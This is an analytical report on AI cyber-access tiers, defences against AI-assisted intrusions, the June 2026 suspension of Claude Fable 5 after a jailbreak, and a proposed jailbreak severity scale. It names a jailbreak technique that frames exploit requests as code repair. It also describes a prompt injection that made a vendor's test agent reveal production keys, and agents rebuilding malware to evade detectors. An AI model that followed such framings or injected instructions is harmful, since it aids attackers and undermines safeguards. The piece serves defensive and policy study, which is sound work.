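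OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) provides the best measurements of what the access tiers change. OpenAI sent its models requests for advanced offensive work, such as developing a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under ordinary access and 2.0% under the Blue tier, which removed the safeguards around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available only under the Red tier, completed 95.0%.

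On these requests, the model's own training accounted for nearly all of the refusals, and passing the checks for Blue made almost no difference. An intruder who stole a Blue account would have gained little for this kind of work, while one who stole a Red account with the specialised model would have got about 63 times as many requests completed as with an ordinary account. The test did not use jailbreaks, which could narrow that gap.

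None of this measures how much misuse the programmes prevent, and the other published figures cover use and flaws found. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has processed up to 300 billion tokens in a month. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that Glasswing's partners have found more than 10,000 serious flaws. These are benefits for defenders, but they would be just as large if attackers were getting the same help elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

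### Burdens and evasion

To join OpenAI's programme, an individual must show government ID and pass other checks, including one on the health of their device. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that, since September 1, individual members have also had to log in with a credential stored on a physical device. The ID check makes it harder to apply under a false identity, while the physical credential makes the account harder to steal, which matters more as the account becomes more powerful.

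Honest applicants can be refused verified access. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a security researcher at a large company describes being turned down after passing the ID check. Support staff said they could do nothing. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. This is one anecdote, but the programme was meant for applicants like this one. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest tier within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though it says high demand is currently delaying Red Team Access decisions. It also warns approved members that some permitted work may still be blocked.

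Another concern is that the companies decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A researcher quoted by IT Brew says it is unclear how much the programme will help people with fewer resources. Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals and offers small testing firms a way to qualify without a well-known accreditation. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announces that the company has set aside $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software.

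Determined attackers can get around ordinary identity controls. One criminal group described in Anthropic's September report got automated sign-ups past the checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces, and took over sessions that real people had verified. The radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reported Anthropic's claim that Alibaba had used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts between May and July to copy Claude's abilities. Neither case involved a vetted security programme, where the checks are stricter, but Anthropic says some groups are trying to reach restricted models through such programmes.

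### Switching to another model

An attacker who can't get help from one provider can try another, or download an open-weight model and run it without a provider. The Mexican attacker used models from two companies, and an attacker in the Cisco Talos logs switched to a model without safeguards.

Open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by some months, so attackers who switch to them still lose some capability. The attackers Unit 42 followed in Mexico and Ecuador apparently kept using commercial models after the bans, which suggests they found the free alternatives worse or less convenient. But open-weight models catch up on any given ability. Anthropic wrote in June that cheap, fast models with powerful hacking skills "are around the corner", and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability even after the company filtered its training.

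Access controls on the best models are therefore better understood as a delay. If open-weight models take six months to match a new ability, the controls give defenders up to six months to find and fix the flaws that ability exposes. A company that installs fixes within a month gets most of the benefit, while one that installs them once a year may get none.

Fixing flaws is already slower than finding them. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations warn that companies are "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers who find and exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Anthropic's Claude Security product, which uses a publicly available model, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. That is a useful pace, but Glasswing's partners alone had found several times as many flaws as were patched.

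### Defences at the intended victim

Whatever model an attacker uses, the attack still has to work on the victim's systems. Patching removes the known flaws that agents exploit quickly. Patching matters more when an attacker can try many targets with little effort, because a company can no longer count on being too obscure or unusual to be worth attacking.

Most of the ShinyHunters intrusions in Anthropic's report began with compromised credentials, and patching does little against these. Replacing credentials regularly limits how long a stolen one works. If keys are replaced weekly, a key stolen at a random moment works for 3.5 days on average and seven at most, whereas one attacker used a victim's AI key for three weeks. Weekly replacement would not have stopped the attacker who took over a cloud system in three hours. It also doesn't help while malicious software on an employee's computer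 keeps collecting the new credentials, as some of the tools in the report did.

Network separation limits how far an intruder can go after getting in. At the Monterrey water utility, Claude failed to guess the single password protecting the server between the office network and the industrial side. This basic defence may have kept an intruder away from the water supply, but one success doesn't show how often such a barrier would hold. Separation also doesn't protect data that a company has given to a supplier. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, a breach at a software firm exposed about 200 of its customers.

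Dragos concludes that companies still need firewalls, patching and password changes, but must also monitor their networks for intruders who get past them. Dragos sells such monitoring, but the speed of these attacks supports its advice. The type of monitoring matters too. In Anthropic's report, a Russian espionage group had AI agents watch for a security product detecting its malware, then rebuild the malware until the product no longer recognised it. A detector that looks for unusual behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying a whole database, doesn't need to have seen the attacker's files.

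### Limits on a company's own agents

When an outsider manipulates an agent, the damage depends on what the company has allowed the agent to do. In Anthropic's September report, an attacker slipped instructions into an AI vendor's automated test environment that made it reveal the credentials it held, including the vendor's production keys for several AI providers. The attacker then used those keys to continue the attack at the vendor's expense. A test environment rarely needs production keys. If this one had held separate keys with a low spending limit, the attacker would have gained much less.

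The same reasoning applies to files, networks and accounts. An agent that summarises customer emails needs permission to read them, but not to delete them or reach the payroll system. OpenAI advises customers who use its less restricted models to run agents away from sensitive systems and the open internet, define which actions the agents may take, and test the sandbox regularly. It presents this as best practice and gives no measurements of the effect. The argument for it is that an operating system with correctly set permissions will deny an agent access to a file however persuasive the hidden instructions are.

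Human approval is useful only if the person reads the request. At ten seconds each, approving 300 commands would take 50 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. If only irreversible actions need approval, such as deleting records, paying an invoice or sending data outside the company, there might be five requests in a session. For Codex, OpenAI recommends an automatic review that examines actions requiring extra permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. This takes less of the user's attention but relies on another system that can make mistakes.

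Logs let a company work out which files a manipulated agent opened and which credentials need replacing, though they don't prevent attacks by themselves. The company should store them where the agent can't change or delete them. In the Mexico attack, one of the attacker's first instructions was to delete the logs.

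## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, three days after releasing it, because the US government had learned of a jailbreak and barred foreigners from using the model. Anthropic restored access 19 days later, after adding a classifier to block the jailbreak. It maintained, however, that the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

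### From the launch to the export order

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Claude, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards by framing a request as repairing code rather than searching it for flaws. Amazon told the government what they had found. Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5*, a digest of news coverage, says the company called administration officials on Thursday night and described a threat to national security. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with the White House by phone.

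The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. US export controls treat giving technology to a noncitizen as an export, even within the country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

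This was the first time the government had used such powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. In a client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation and advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality.

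A jailbreak's danger has little to do with the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, the order would have cut off a Canadian hospital's security team and left an American intruder with full access. The order protected against American attackers only because Anthropic could not make that check and so could not apply the order as written.

On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

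### What the Amazon report proved

The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. According to CNAS, the administration said a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported the jailbreak. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, and that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. It is unclear how long Anthropic had to do so, because Fortune could not establish when Amazon first contacted the company.

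Officials had reason to worry that Friday. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model behind stronger safeguards, and a large technology company had just reported getting past them. If the report was as serious as it sounded, attackers could have been using the same technique while officials looked into it. Waiting risked irreversible harm, such as the theft of a database, while the government could later lift an export order.

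The same day, Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. When it later tested this more fully, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's June 12 statement did not mention this code, but its June 30 account did, and reported that all eight models the company tried, including the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

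The most detailed outside account is Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. She believes she is the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report. Anthropic gave it to her and asked for her opinion, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (extract in Willison, 2026). Moussouris writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They then needed several manual steps to turn the models' output into scripts that tested the repairs.

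Moussouris's view is that there was no jailbreak. Defenders find a flaw, fix it and check that the fix works, and she thinks a coding model that can't help with this is of little use to them. Willison similarly says that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. Moussouris describes scripts that test repairs, while Anthropic describes code that demonstrates an exploit. They may well mean the same code, since a test of a repair has to check whether the flaw is still there.

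These arguments are convincing about what the Amazon researchers obtained, but less so about what someone else could have obtained with the same technique. Known and planted flaws are a poor test of a model's upper limits, because many models can find them. If the technique had also led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model could find, it would have made attackers much more capable. Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes testing this. Anthropic's statement that the technique exposed no "Mythos-level" abilities is therefore best read as describing the cases in the report.

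Other tests of Fable 5's safeguards had mixed results. Researchers at CAISI, the AI testing centre of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, examined the safeguards from before and after it. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. But CNAS, citing Anthropic's model card, writes that AISI developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent work within days. Anthropic says that no tester found a universal jailbreak, so AISI's was presumably narrower, but CNAS does not describe its scope.

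*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. FAR.AI published the results on July 29, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so they may overstate how secure the June version was. Even so, Fable 5 seems a strange first choice for a government worried about weak safeguards, unless it considered the underlying model far more dangerous than the others.

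More than a hundred security experts called on the government to rescind the order, according to Techzine. Their open letter is good evidence that defenders valued the models but weak evidence about the jailbreak, because, as Moussouris acknowledges, the signatories had not read the report. She also cites the precedent of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls. In 2013, it added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks. Moussouris served in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

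Anthropic's broadest objection was to the government's standard. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof that supports this argument, in which Apostol Vassilev of NIST shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. A government that wants to withdraw dangerous models without withdrawing all of them therefore needs a way to tell how serious a jailbreak is.

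### The new classifier and the safety margin

Although Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, it worked with the government to train a classifier against it. The classifier blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure does not measure how well the classifier handles variations on the technique.

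When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic aims to withhold capabilities that only Fable 5 has. Opus 4.8 was among the models that had matched Fable 5 on Amazon's examples, so the block protects people mainly when the Amazon researchers' technique would have produced something stronger than they got.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix, at least for this one technique, but right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It does not say how many more, so it is hard to judge whether the change was worthwhile. Work that has nothing to do with breaking into systems can also trigger the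 safeguards. Resilient Cyber's article gives a first-hand example, in which a classifier interrupted a search for recent jailbreak research on Fable 5 and moved the conversation to Opus 4.8.

In early July, Anthropic published a more detailed list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It sorts security work into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
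| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, tampering with logs | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to users it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
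| Benign use | Fixing simple or known flaws, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow it; any blocks are probably false positives |

The safety margin largely overlaps with the low-risk category, so defenders lose help with work that Anthropic would like to allow. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic places the Amazon jailbreak in this margin, but the examples in the report seem to span three categories. Fixing a known flaw is benign, and finding one that other models can also find is low-risk. Code that demonstrates an exploit looks more like exploit development, which Anthropic lists as high-risk, with no exception for what other models can already do. Anthropic's case for calling the jailbreak minor therefore has to rest on how little the code added to what attackers already had.

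The list also cannot fully separate finding flaws from fixing them. A model has to recognise a flaw before it can repair it, so a provider cannot remove the ability to find flaws without also losing the ability to fix them. The provider can still restrict how much the model explains or whether it writes an exploit.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic had no agreed standard to support its claim that the jailbreak was minor, and the government had none for deciding when to act. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. They modeled it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10.

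The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes, and the sum determines its initial level. CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier, and the two sets overlap.

| Anthropic's axis | Scores low when | Scores high when | Closest CNAS axis |
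|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts | Unlocks: how dangerous the released content is |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works across many targets and kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Partly diffusion |
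| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public | Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it |
| None | | | Depth: whether it works in one exchange, a long conversation or extended agent work |

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its scores on the other axes. For all others, the sum of the axis scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance when no quick fix exists or when the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they cannot lower it.

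In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021 would have scored high for capability gain. If it worked only on that flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, lowering the total. Reviewers could still have raised the final level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so even when the technique is narrow.

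Today the same output would be CJS-0, even if the jailbreak were public and worked on the first try, because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

By the same reasoning, the Amazon jailbreak would be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything in the report. If the technique could also have uncovered flaws that only Fable 5 can find, the level could be much higher, particularly since news coverage has made the technique easy to discover. With the scale, both sides would have known to compare what the technique produced on hard examples with what other models produced, but the scale alone would not have settled the argument in June.

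When one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers everywhere gain a new tool. Because the baseline moves, similar jailbreaks of other companies' models are then scored as less severe. If the baseline includes what anyone can extract from a competitor's model for $300, a provider's severity scores could fall without any improvement in its own safeguards. The lower scores would correctly measure what a jailbreak adds for an attacker, but they would be a poor guide to how well the provider protects its model.

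### Agents and other gaps in the scale

The scale is better suited to rating new abilities than savings in effort. Claude gave the intruder in Mexico speed and knowledge they lacked, rather than new techniques. Yet Anthropic's capability axis gives most weight to outputs that help experts and less to those that help only novices. If reviewers decided that existing tools could do the same work, they would score the gain at zero and would not go on to score the axis that measures effort.

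A person might need four hours to break into one poorly maintained server by hand with a public exploit. If supervising an agent takes ten minutes per server, the same person can attack 24 times as many servers in a working day. A reviewer who looked at a single break-in might find no capability gain, because the person could already have done it by hand, but the whole campaign would have many more victims.

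Log4Shell raises the same problem, because rating a jailbreak by whether the jailbroken agent can find the flaw would miss most of what the agent adds to a scanner. A scanner reports that a server has the flaw, while an agent might also get in, look around and decide what to copy, on every unpatched server it can find. Anthropic could measure capability gain over a whole operation and count the hours an attacker saves. The wording of the top score leaves some room for this, since it mentions speeding up experts.

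CNAS's depth axis would partly solve the problem, because it separates a jailbreak that works in one exchange from one that lasts through long agent work. AISI's experience with Fable 5, where the first took hours and the second took days, suggests that the difference is real. But depth does not measure what the agent can reach. Resilient Cyber argues that jailbreaking a customer-service chatbot carries a different risk from jailbreaking an agent that controls a company's live systems, even when the technique is identical, so a severity score has to account for the systems and data within reach. A provider cannot know this for every customer, so deployers would have to work out that part of the score themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most will not, because most companies never adjusted CVSS scores to their own circumstances either.

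Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random, partly because the score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced CVSS as the basis for repair deadlines in federal agencies. Similarly, none of Anthropic's four axes measures whether attackers are using a jailbreak. Anthropic does mention active use in its description of the most severe class, for which it promises to begin deploying protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

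Who does the scoring also matters. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for several developers. Drawing on that experience, Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies listen to outside findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee that they will act. Capability gain leaves the most room for such disputes. Anthropic made this kind of judgement about Fable 5.1 when it expected weaker models to match the four working exploits that Trajectory Labs had obtained. Anthropic may have been right, but a company grading its own model has an interest in reaching that conclusion. A scale would be more credible if someone else compared the model with others.

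### What followed by December 2026

Interest in a common scale has spread beyond Anthropic's partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, had proposed a CVSS-style system that rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Four months after Anthropic's draft, the industry was still working from proposals. The security organisation OWASP has been developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, with members from NIST, CISA, Anthropic and other companies. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of that project, would prefer that the project control the jailbreak scale rather than the companies being rated.

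The companies seem to prefer to run their own standards body. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up an organisation for safety standards, without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early 2027. It could bring consistent scoring sooner than legislation would, but it would not by itself resolve Gleave's complaint, because the developers would still control the standard that determines which outside findings count.

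Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Researchers can therefore report a finding to Anthropic before contacting the White House. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. Officials could then compare a reported jailbreak with their own tests instead of relying on either company's account.

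The government's legal powers are a separate problem. In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, goes further. It would have NIST, the national laboratories and the security and health agencies define hazard levels for AI, much as the government already does for nuclear facilities, and specify the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover cyberattacks, and the agencies would have six months to publish them. Independent examiners would then check that companies had the required safeguards in place. An official deciding whether to withdraw a model would need both these levels, which would rate the model, and Anthropic's scale, which rates the jailbreak,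 because a patch may be enough for a trivial jailbreak of a very dangerous model or a serious jailbreak of a weak one.

CNAS proposes that, in the days after a jailbreak is reported, CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce it and its variants, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. The response could then range from patching the model to limiting access to verified users to taking it offline. In June, the government instead restricted Fable 5 first, on a Friday, and the fuller comparison with eight other models came out only on the day it lifted the controls.
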